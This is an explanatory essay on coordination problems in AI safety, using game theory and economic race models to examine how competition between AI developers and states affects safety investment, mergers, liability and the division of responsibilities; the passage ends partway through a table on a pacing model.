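# Coordination problems in AI safety and the division of responsibilities among developers, firms and states

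## What the coordination problem is and what dividing responsibilities means

A coordination problem arises when several parties would all do better by acting together, but each has enough reason or fear not to when deciding alone. In AI safety, the parties are mostly companies and governments, and they struggle to coordinate on taking precautions. Every company that builds advanced AI might prefer to test its models thoroughly before release, but each might still rush because it expects the others to rush. States can face the same problem with one another. Proposed remedies include agreements, laws, inspections and fines. All of them depend on dividing responsibilities, which means deciding which party must do a safety task, which must check it, and which is accountable for failure.

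Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Downstream firms adapt those models or build products on them, such as a bank's customer-service assistant or a tool that drafts contracts. Outside evaluators test models and review developers' safety work. Governments write the rules and also worry about falling behind other governments.

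Most of these parties gain something from speed. A developer that arrives first can patent its methods or keep them secret, win customers who would find it costly to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers, as Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Downstream firms want the newest model before their competitors have it. Governments stand to gain power as well as money. In the role-playing exercises behind *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), the government tended to focus on competition with China while the AI labs focused on rapid development. Because players were imagining these roles, the exercises are better evidence of what people expect governments to do than of what governments actually do. Evaluators gain little from speed directly, but they depend on developers for access,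 which gives them some reason not to delay a release.

They all gain from safety too. Developers and downstream firms lose customers and reputation and face lawsuits when accidents happen. Evaluators have nothing to offer if their approval is meaningless, and governments have to deal with whatever goes wrong on their territory. Many of the people involved also care about safety for its own sake. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites a statement on pacing the frontier that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up.

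### Costs that fall on others

An externality is a cost of one party's action that falls on others, so the party leaves it out when deciding what to do. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles that might have had a brake fault. Someone who buys such a car carries part of the risk and can punish the maker by shopping elsewhere. A pedestrian the car might hit also carries part of the risk but, not being a customer, can't punish the maker this way. AI products put many people who aren't customers in the same position. If a court buys biased software to assess defendants before trial, for example, the defendants suffer far more than the court does.

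Free riding means benefiting from others' safety work without contributing to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Free Rider Problem*, the temptation arises when what a party receives depends mainly on what others contribute, when it would give up more by contributing than it would get back, and when its choice hardly affects what the others do. Juvshik, in *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*, applied the idea to the March 2023 open letter that asked AI labs to pause training of systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. A company that ignored the pause would have gained ground on those that kept it, and would later have shared in the benefits of their caution. Juvshik concluded that good intentions would not be enough without enforceable rules.

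Externalities and coordination problems overlap, but an industry can have one without the other. If AI harms fell entirely on outsiders, and developers did not mind, developers would have nothing to coordinate about. They would all willingly spend too little on safety, and only an outside rule could stop them. "Cutting corners" here means spending less time or money on safety than a developer would choose without pressure from rivals. An agreement among developers can fix that shortfall, but not any harm that none of them wanted to avoid. Nor is every failure to coordinate bad for the public. A price war hurts the firms in it and helps their customers, which is why agreements between rivals are suspect under competition law.

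### Two games with different cures

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes two situations that look alike to an observer. In the examples below, two developers, A and B, each choose whether to be careful or cut corners. The first number in each cell is what A gets, and the second is what B gets. Higher is better, and the numbers are only illustrative.

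| First game | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A cuts corners** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by cutting corners whatever B does. If B is careful, A gets 4 instead of 3, and if B is not, A gets 1 instead of 0. B reasons the same way, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Trust does not help, because A would still gain by cutting corners even if A were certain that B would be careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which arises with any payoffs in the same order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to an experiment that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation ran in early 1950.

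Now suppose a regulator charges a penalty of 2 to any developer that cuts corners. A lone corner-cutter gets 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would get by being careful. If both cut corners, each gets −1, and either would do better to switch to care and take the 0. Care has become the better reply in every case, and neither developer needs to trust the other. (Any penalty above 1 would do, because cutting corners never gains more than 1 point over care.)

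The penalty does have to reach both cases, though. Suppose it lands only on a developer that cuts corners alone, perhaps because nobody complains when everyone is doing it. Then lone corner-cutting pays 2, joint corner-cutting still pays 1, and each developer will take care only if it expects the other to. *Assuring Cooperation*, a 2010 conference paper, argues that all the standard solutions to prisoner's dilemmas end up here in the real world, in a game of a different kind:

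| Second game | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A cuts corners** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each developer now does best by matching the other. If the other is careful, a developer gets 4 from care and 3 from cutting corners; if the other cuts corners, it gets 0 from care and 2 from cutting corners. Both outcomes are stable, and both developers prefer the careful one. Names for this game include the assurance game, the trust dilemma and the stag hunt, after a fable from Rousseau in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone.

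In the second game, A will be careful without the threat of a penalty if it is sure enough that B will be careful too. Let *p* be the probability that B is careful. Being careful earns A an average of 4*p*, while cutting corners earns it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. A therefore does better by being careful only when *p* is above two thirds. A developer that has no idea what its rival will do, and so assumes the chances are fifty-fifty, will cut corners, even though both would prefer that both be careful.

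Assurance can come from a commitment device, an arrangement that penalizes a party for breaking a promise so that others can rely on it. It can also come from verification, the means by which one party checks that another has kept its commitments. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), an argument against a race between states to build superintelligence, distinguishes commitment devices, which change the payoffs, from verification, which only lets each side see what the other is doing. The paper argues that no penalty is likely to be large enough to hold a state to its promise when it believes its survival is at stake, and so favors verification. Companies are easier to bind because courts can fine them.

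People who favour racing to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) usually assume that states are in the first game. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls this assumption a central tenet of their case and rejects it. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that states are in the second game. It argues that a race risks war, loss of control over the AI and a dangerous concentration of power at home, so each state would hold back if it believed the other would.

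In the 2026 forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, the answer depends on the risk. If nobody builds superintelligence, neither side gains or loses anything. A side that builds it alone gains *W* if the AI stays under control and loses *D* if it does not, and the probability of disaster is *p*. Building alone beats mutual restraint only if (1 − *p*)*W* is greater than *pD*, which means *p* must be below *W*/(*W* + *D*). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the first game turns into the second at a risk of 10 per cent. One reader objected that a leader might value winning enormously, for example as an escape from ageing and death, which would raise the threshold.

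That seems the right way to look at it, but it means that one competitor who dismisses the risk is enough to produce the bad outcome. Suppose A thinks disaster unlikely and has the payoffs of the first game, while B takes the danger seriously and has those of the second. A will cut corners whatever B does. B would have liked to trust A but, knowing this, will cut corners too, because a payoff of 2 is better than 0.

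### The 2019 argument about companies

"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development", by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, is an early statement of the problem as it applies to AI companies. It compares AI with more established industries such as pharmaceuticals, where companies also profit from reaching the market quickly. It argues that three forces keep those companies from racing each other to the bottom on safety. Customers pay less for dangerous products and remember who sold them. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, makes accidents expensive. Regulators forbid or fine the worst behaviour.

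Askell and colleagues argue that each of these forces may be weaker for AI. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model any better than airline passengers can judge aviation software. The company itself may not know how its system will fail, and the regulator usually knows less. Courts struggle with harms so diffuse that no one company clearly caused them, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online. They also struggle with harms larger than a company or its insurer can pay for, since a firm that can lose only what it owns has little reason to worry about losses beyond that. Companies can move to another country to avoid rules they dislike. If capabilities advance quickly, lawsuits and customer complaints arrive too late, which makes preventive measures, such as industry standards or international oversight, more useful.

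Competition then makes things worse. When one company cuts safety work to go faster, its rivals can expect to finish lower in the race, so they cut theirs too. Researchers had already derived a similar spiral in formal race models. The companies end up in roughly the same positions as if everyone had been careful, but with more dangerous systems.

The paper lists five factors that make cooperation more likely, and the second table gives each an exact meaning. High trust is the probability *p*. Shared upside is the 4 that each developer gets when both take care. Low exposure means that a careful developer loses little if its rival is careless; here exposure is severe, because the careful developer gets 0. Low advantage means gaining little by cutting corners against a careful rival, here the 3. Shared downside means that everyone suffers when everyone cuts corners, here the 2. Changing any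 one of these four payoffs by one point in the helpful direction lowers the trust that A needs from two thirds to one half, so modest changes can matter and can substitute for each other.

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper, gives examples from older industries. Electronics makers had to use lead-free solder to sell in the European Union, so a firm that complied had little to fear from one that did not (low exposure). A company that departs from the USB standard gains little, because its plugs fit nothing (low advantage). After the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, American nuclear operators set up and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a private body, to inspect their plants, because one operator's accident had damaged them all. The paper adds that the institute has a better reputation than the chemical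 industry's voluntary programme, Responsible Care, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose penalties, which matters for any plan to let an industry police itself.

The paper's argument is theoretical and includes no measurement of how much safety work any company actually gave up. It assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, though the paper concedes that late entrants in other industries often do better because they can learn from the leader's research. It also treats companies as if they cared only about profit, an assumption the paper calls implausible and a kind of worst case. The paper warns that talking about companies this way can make it come true. The argument also reduces many degrees of care to a yes-or-no choice. Its single-round tables probably make cooperation look harder than it is, because real companies deal with each other repeatedly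 and so have chances to build trust and to retaliate. In the paper, "cooperation" means that each company keeps up an acceptable level of safety work while still competing over products.

### Whose effort decides the outcome

So far we have assumed that each developer has its own payoff from taking care. But safety is often a shared good, and then the way separate efforts combine matters a great deal. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021), which summarizes a review de Neufville wrote with Seth Baum, lists this among the structural features that determine how hard an AI problem is to solve. Some problems depend mainly on a single actor, while others require many to contribute.

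In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian used the defence of a city to analyse three cases. If one wall protects the city and every builder's work strengthens it, safety depends on the builders' total effort. If the wall varies in height and attackers come over at the lowest point, safety depends on the weakest contributor. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the best contributor alone.

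In Varian's model, each party *i* chooses an effort *x*, at a cost *c* per unit, and receives a value *v* if the system holds. If *P* is the probability that the system holds, party 1 maximises *P*·*v*₁ − *c*₁*x*₁. With two parties, the total value to the group is *v*₁ + *v*₂, but party 1 leaves *v*₂, the value to party 2, out of its calculation, and this omitted value is the externality.

Under total effort, the party with the most to gain relative to its cost does all the work, the others free ride, and the total always falls short of what would be best for the group. The same happens when the best contributor determines the outcome. When the weakest link determines it, no one free rides, because no party can rely on another's greater effort. Each party gains from matching the other's effort, up to its own limit, but gains nothing from exceeding it. Many levels of effort are then stable,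 from zero up to a ceiling set by whoever has least to gain from safety relative to its cost. The second game works this way, and if the parties are identical, the highest stable level is also the best one for the group. If their costs differ, each additional party could be a weaker link than the rest, so reliability falls as the number of parties grows, whereas under total effort it rises.

AI safety has examples of each. Money spent on shared safety research adds up. If one developer releases a model that can help terrorists build a biological weapon, it can undo the caution of all the others. A single good method for detecting deception in models might serve everyone, but only if everyone adopts it, so the outcome again depends on the weakest link.

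When preventing failure depends on the parties' total effort, Varian finds that the law should make the party that can do it most cheaply liable for everyone else's losses. That rule fails when prevention depends on the weakest link, because every party must then make an effort, and a party that expects full compensation has no reason to. In that case, a court does better to set a standard of due care and make any party that falls below it pay damages.

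### Three duties under one word

The statement "the developer is responsible for safety" is ambiguous because "responsible" can refer to at least three duties: doing a safety task before anything goes wrong, checking that another party did it, or paying compensation if harm occurs. For example, suppose a firm sells an app that advises patients about their medicines and runs on a frontier developer's model. The developer might have a duty to test the model for dangerous medical answers, an outside evaluator might have a duty to review those tests, and the firm might have a duty to compensate a patient harmed by the app.

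The duty to pay acts like the penalty in the first game. The duty to check supplies the assurance that the second game requires. The first game also needs checking, since nobody can fine a lapse unless someone detects it. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that enforcing contributions with penalties replaces one free rider problem with a more tolerable one, because somebody has to pay for the monitoring.

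The duties are divided in three ways. The first is along the supply chain, between the developer that trains a model and the firms that build on it. The second is between those who do the work and those who check it, which raises the question of how independent a checker can be when it relies on the company it inspects. The third is between levels of government. An American state, the federal government and an international body might each claim the same task, or each leave it to the others.

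Sharing a task can also make it less likely that anyone does it. Cheng (2005) showed in *Redundancy and Reliability* that adding backup can make a system less reliable, because people assigned to the same job free-ride on each other. Suppose one diligent reviewer misses ten in a hundred dangerous faults. Two such reviewers, working independently, would together miss only one in a hundred. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and now misses forty in a hundred, they would together miss sixteen, more than a single reviewer who knew nobody else was checking. The medicines app could fail in this way. The developer knows the model but assumes that the firm will test it on patients' questions, while the firm knows the patients but assumes that the developer has already done so.

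## Models in which more competitors mean less safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small model to show how much safety is lost in a race and whether a third developer would make it worse. A simpler model, with two developers that either take care or cut corners, is enough to show how a race goes wrong but does not answer those questions. *AI & Society* published the paper in 2016, and economists writing about AI races in 2026 still compare their own models with it.

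### A race that depends on the winner's caution

In one model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum *µ*, and each team picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone, so a winner with a safety level of 0.6 has a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Only the winner's system runs, so the losers' precautions make no difference.

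A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*. The number *e* is enmity, the loss a team feels when a rival wins safely. At *e* = 0, teams do not mind who wins. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. (Teams that would rather see a disaster than a rival's success would have an *e* above 1, a case the paper leaves out.)

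Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the gap between them *Δ*. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the follower has to make up the gap by being less careful than the leader, so its own safety must fall just below *s* − *Δ*. Its AI then works with roughly that probability, so overtaking is worth about *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower is indifferent when the two are equal:

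*s* − *Δ* = *s*(1 − *e*), so *s* = *Δ*/*e*

The leader chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, or complete safety if the gap is larger than the enmity, because being more careful would let the follower overtake it and being less careful would add risk without any benefit. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule and apply it to any number of teams by using the gap between the best two.

With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6. The follower could win by cutting its own safety to 0.3, but that would be worth 0.3 to it, the same as standing aside (0.6 × 0.5). If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 70 per cent. The same team wins with the same lead and the follower still builds nothing, so the leader takes the extra risk only to keep the follower from trying.

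*Δ*/*e* is the safest stable outcome, but there can be others, so the formula if anything overstates safety. If the follower in the first example takes no precautions, the leader has to lower its own to 0.3 to stay ahead, and then neither can gain by changing alone.

### What the teams know and how many there are

Since capabilities are random, the overall risk is an average over all possible races, and it depends on what the teams know when they choose.

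If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all the teams choose the same safety level *s*. The paper described this as close to the state of AI research in 2013, when groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. The reduction also lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams and 1/*n* is the chance that this team would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. More teams mean less safety here because a team's precautions matter only if it wins, and each team is less likely to win when there are more of them.

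If each team knows its own capability but not the others', the weakest teams take the most risk. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. If all capabilities are public, *s* = *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is the gap between the top two teams. Extra teams then reduce safety by narrowing this gap, which averages *µ*/(*n* + 1).

The table gives the probability of disaster in each case, calculated from the paper's formulas with *µ* = 1. At that value, the best possible team taking full precautions would only tie with the worst possible team taking none.

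| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every row. But adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With *µ* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams then skimp on safety and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

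Ignorance is the safest condition throughout, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. In the table, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge at an enmity of 0.5, but with two teams, an enmity of 1 and *µ* = 2, the risk is 33 per cent with private knowledge and 42 per cent with public. The harmful information here is about capability, whereas the verification that developers need before they can trust each other is mostly about precautions, so the result doesn't mean that developers should hide everything from each other. The model can't be used to predict the effect of inspecting precautions, because its teams choose all at once and never see each other's choices. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

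Their main advice is to reduce enmity, for example by sharing technology or agreeing on common aims, and to encourage teams to merge. They also suggest steering research towards approaches in which skimping on precautions saves little time.

### Firms that divide a budget between speed and safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, chance determines capability, and developers choose only their level of safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm instead divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in "doom", the paper's word for an existential catastrophe.

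The paper's central result is that fragmentation, or spreading the same total resources over more firms, leads the industry to put less of them into safety and more into speed. AGI therefore arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

A much simpler model shows why more competitors can mean less safety. Each firm spends a share *x* of its budget on speed, its chance of winning equals its portion of the industry's total speed, and its AGI is safe with probability 1 − *x*. A firm gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 otherwise. With *N* equal firms, each ends up spending (*N* − 1)/(2*N* − 1) of its budget on speed, which is 33 per cent with two firms, 40 per cent with three and 47 per cent with ten. When there are two firms, each supplies half of the industry's speed, so buying 1 per cent more speed raises its chance of winning by only about half a per cent, compared with about 0.9 per cent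 when there are ten. The extra spending reduces safety by the same amount either way, so firms with more rivals buy more speed.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that achieving AGI has a positive expected value for a firm only below a critical market size. Above that size the expected value is negative, but firms race anyway. A hypothetical example shows how this can be rational. Suppose that safe AGI is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the losers, that doom is worth −20 to every firm, and that the race has raised the chance of doom to 40 per cent. Winning then has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, while losing to a rival has an expected value of −0.4 × 20 = −8. Each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but would rather build it than let a rival do so.

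In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, Dziuda said such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The authors think this helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it. This also means a company can be sincere when it asks for regulation, because a rule that binds every company relieves the pressure on each.

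Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on whether the industry is above or below the critical size. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because each firm can do more safety work without falling behind. In a crowded market, they have the opposite effect. A limit on computing power, which many people propose to slow the race, could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry of two or three firms.

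### What this implies for mergers

Competition authorities usually block mergers that would leave customers with too few sellers. In this model, a merger between AGI developers can have a benefit that the usual review would miss, because it removes a competitor and gives the combined firm more to spend on safety. Dziuda described the resulting policy as limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The paper finds only that consolidation can improve welfare "in some environments". An authority would need to know whether the industry is above or below the critical size, and to weigh any gain in safety against higher prices and more concentrated power. It would also have to decide how to treat faster innovation, which merger reviews normally count as a benefit of competition but which is part of the danger in this model.

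Two other remedies do not change the number of private firms. In the model, a firm that can credibly commit to a slower, safer path should lead its rivals to slow down too, and everyone can end up better off. A cautious public project can have a similar effect on private developers, even though it adds a competitor. Safety therefore depends on how the entrant behaves as well as on the number of competitors.

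Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about a single firm's restraint, and puts numbers on the effect of entry. Gan's model covers the "takeoff" period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to put into capability research. Slower research leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up, and *V* is the reduction in total risk from one more month of delay. A lab keeps slowing down only while *V* exceeds a certain hurdle. With *N* labs racing, they settle where

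*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate (how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later), *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake for the labs. *N* appears twice because each lab counts only 1/*N* of the risk it adds and has *N* − 1 rivals to take the prize from. If all labs followed a single rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would slow until *V* fell to *r*. In Gan's main example, the hurdle is 5.0 per cent a month for two labs, 8.3 per cent for three and 10.6 per cent for four, compared with 0.25 per cent under the common rule.

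| Labs | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figures in the row for three racing labs are inputs to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set *κ* so that three labs would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The model produces the large differences between the rows, but these shrink if the technology is less dangerous to begin with. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead, the gap between racing and the common rule falls from 69 percentage points to 21.

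Suppose one of the three labs slows to the common-rule level on its own. Its rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. That is only about a quarter of the reduction if the rule bound all three. If the lab slows by less, its rivals may even speed up when the prize is not large enough compared with what each lab keeps anyway.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms share a fixed pool of resources, however many firms there are. In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own computing power, which is closer to what happens when a rich company enters the field, and adding labs still raises the risk. If each lab also brings its own danger, so that four labs are riskier than three at the same speed, individual labs can become somewhat more cautious as their number grows beyond three. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

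### When a third competitor makes the race safer

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches the opposite result from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which Polborn co-wrote a year later. The 2025 paper opens with physicists' fear in 1942 that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In the model, each competitor chooses how loosely to restrain its technology. Looser restraints make the technology stronger in the contest that follows, but beyond some unknown point they trigger a catastrophe that destroys everyone. The risk depends only on the loosest restraints that anyone chooses.

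All the competitors end up as lax about safety as the one most eager to win, even if some care much less about winning. A more careful competitor would gain strength by matching that level, without adding any risk.

A sole developer would be safer than two competitors, but beyond two, extra competitors make the best stable outcome safer. A developer's benefit from loosening restraints slightly is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*² for *N* competitors, which is 0.25 for two, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. With many rivals, a small edge is unlikely to decide the contest. Because "dead is dead", as Polborn puts it, the harm to the developer itself hardly changes as competitors are added.

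In one of Polborn's examples, the gain from winning is a tenth as large as the loss from a catastrophe, and being 10 per cent looser than an equal rival improves a competitor's odds by a third. The chance of catastrophe is then 6.7 per cent with two competitors and 6.1 per cent with three, so adding a third reduces the risk only slightly. The risk depends far more on how decisive an advantage is than on the number of competitors. If being 10 per cent looser multiplied the odds by 17, two competitors would accept a 42 per cent chance of catastrophe. There is also always a second stable outcome in which everyone drops all restraint, because no one can make the world safer by holding back alone.

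Polborn's result differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues because Polborn assumes that a loser's system can cause the disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's can, so a team with many rivals, which is likely to lose, discounts the danger of its own recklessness. Polborn's assumption removes that discount. It also seems closer to AI today, with several companies training and releasing powerful models at the same time. But firms in Polborn's model lose only strength through restraint. When they also have a budget to divide, as in the 2026 paper, more competitors are dangerous again.

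In these models, two rivals are more dangerous than one developer alone, but the models differ on whether a third raises or lowers the risk. A merger between two of three leading labs would cut the risk from 75 to 53 per cent by Gan's figures, but would raise it slightly in Polborn's model.

### How much the winner has to take

The race in *Racing to the Precipice* is fully decisive, meaning that the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck, so a state with a lower score sometimes wins. They find that less decisive races are usually safer.

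Luck also changes the finding about information. When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and feel less pressure, or that they are close and abandon caution. The second effect is stronger if a tiny lead guarantees victory, so the warning about too much information applies mainly to such races. In other races, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner's precautions count. The more the loser's precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each state can free-ride on the other's efforts.

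Gan's figures support the same conclusion. Making the contest half as decisive lowers the risk with three labs from 75 to 49 per cent, and awarding the prize regardless of speed lowers it to 12 per cent. If each lab instead counts all the risk it adds, the risk falls to 33 per cent with the contest still in place. The two causes multiply each other, so removing either one eliminates most of the risk, and the share attributed to each depends on which is removed first.

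It is uncertain how decisive finishing first would be in the real race. It would help a company but not settle who leads if customers can easily switch to a better AI system released later. But if the first company to reach AGI can use it to pull further ahead, the models that make finishing first more decisive are the better guide.

In all of these models, developers choose only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that questions about what rivals can observe and how they might coordinate over time do not arise in a static race like that of Armstrong and colleagues. Real developers choose again with every new AI model and can hide some of what they have, which can help or hurt safety.

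### When customers pay for safety

Every model so far assumes that a company loses ground in the race by putting effort into safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an everyday commercial case, in which a company delays a release for more testing and loses customers to a less cautious competitor. But competition should increase safety if customers' choices, liability and the other forces that Askell and colleagues saw in older industries reward care enough.

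*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses competition between firms that build on the same AI model. Several travel agencies, for example, might use it in chatbots that answer customers' questions. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers a penalty or damage to its reputation. Safety training makes such accidents rarer and so lowers the agency's costs, which lets it take business from its rivals. Because part of the agency's gain is its rivals' loss, competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits.

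This reply drops the assumption that safety always reduces speed or strength. In Tsoy's model, extra safety training never makes the AI less useful, and a safer product is a better one. The result applies to the firms that sell to customers. The company that supplies the underlying model may still invest too little in safety, because the fees it receives from those firms don't compensate it for the full benefit of its safety work.

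Tsoy analyzes only lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks. I think the two sides of this argument are mostly describing different harms.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It predicts that fierce competition will lead developers to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, partly because safety is hard to separate from product quality. It also argues that frontier developers neglect research into catastrophic risks, and cites a growing number of reports of companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Customers can punish a developer whose chatbot regularly gives bad advice, but they have no track record by which to judge the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. They also may not care about harm to someone else, such as the person shown in a fake intimate image.

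A government can try to extend the market's rewards for safety. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) proposes enforceable minimum standards and a market that rewards companies for exceeding them. The standards would stop a careless company from undercutting the rest, and the rewards would give companies a reason to compete on safety beyond the minimum.

Liability affects a company's decision to race differently from fear of the catastrophe itself. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a disaster that would hit every competitor does not deter any of them from racing, however large it is. Each company expects to suffer the same loss whether it deploys first or a rival does, so the loss cancels out when the company compares the two outcomes. The loss cancels completely only if the disaster is equally likely whoever wins, which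 is not the case in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the winner's own care changes the odds. Damages do not cancel because they fall only on the company at fault, but no company could pay for the worst disasters in these models.

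## A model of two firms that can wait for safety research

Developers in the race models above choose their speed or level of caution only once, so none can slow down and see whether a rival does the same. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia, models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Fudenberg and Koh begin by citing an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for pacing frontier AI development. They ask when firms that care only about profit would do this without a government making them.

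### Speed, capability and the safety threshold

Each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is its accumulated speed, so a firm that races for ten months gains ten points, and a firm that pauses keeps what it has. A safety threshold stands for the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions. It rises at a fixed rate *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. The threshold therefore rises more slowly than a racing firm's capability but faster than a pausing firm's.

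The risk of disaster depends on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold. The less capable firm adds nothing to the risk. At or below the threshold there is no risk. Above it, disaster can happen at any moment, at a rate that stays the same or rises as the distance grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing does not remove the danger immediately, because models that are already ahead of safety research stay dangerous until the threshold reaches them.

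Until a disaster occurs, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profit at the rate exp(*αA* − *βB*). The firm's profit rises with its own capability at the rate *α* and falls with its rival's at the smaller rate *β*, so both firms gain when they advance together. Development costs nothing, so the risk of disaster is the only reason to slow down. In weighing that risk, each firm counts only the profits it would lose and ignores the harm to anyone else.

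Fudenberg and Koh look mainly for Markov perfect equilibria. A strategy is Markov if a firm's speed depends only on the current position (here, the two capabilities and the threshold) and not on how the firms got there. This rules out strategies that punish a rival for its past conduct, such as racing forever because it once broke a promise. A pair of Markov strategies is a Markov perfect equilibrium if, from every possible position, neither firm could do better by changing its own strategy.

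### Racing and pacing

In the racing profile, both firms race at all times. In the pacing profile, what a firm does depends on whether it is ahead:

- A follower races until it draws level.
- A leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until the threshold or the follower catches up. If the threshold arrives first, the leader moves along with it at speed *g*. The chosen distance can be zero, and from some positions the leader never pauses.
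- Tied firms race while they are below the threshold and keep level with it once they reach it. If they are slightly above it, they pause. If they are far above it, they race.

The leader would give up its advantage and let its rival catch up because the rival will join it in slowing down only when the two are level. The rival adds no risk while it is behind.

The following illustrative path uses numbers scaled from an example in the paper. Racing adds one point of capability a month, and the threshold rises by half a point. Each point raises a firm's own profit by about 2 per cent and lowers its rival's by about 1 per cent. The firms discount future profits at 3 per cent a month. The risk of disaster is 0.9 per cent a month whenever the leader is above the threshold.

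| Month | Threshold | Leader | Follower | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 24 | 22 | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 2 | 21 | 24 | 24 | Both pause |
| 8 | 24 | 24 | 24 | Both advance at half speed |
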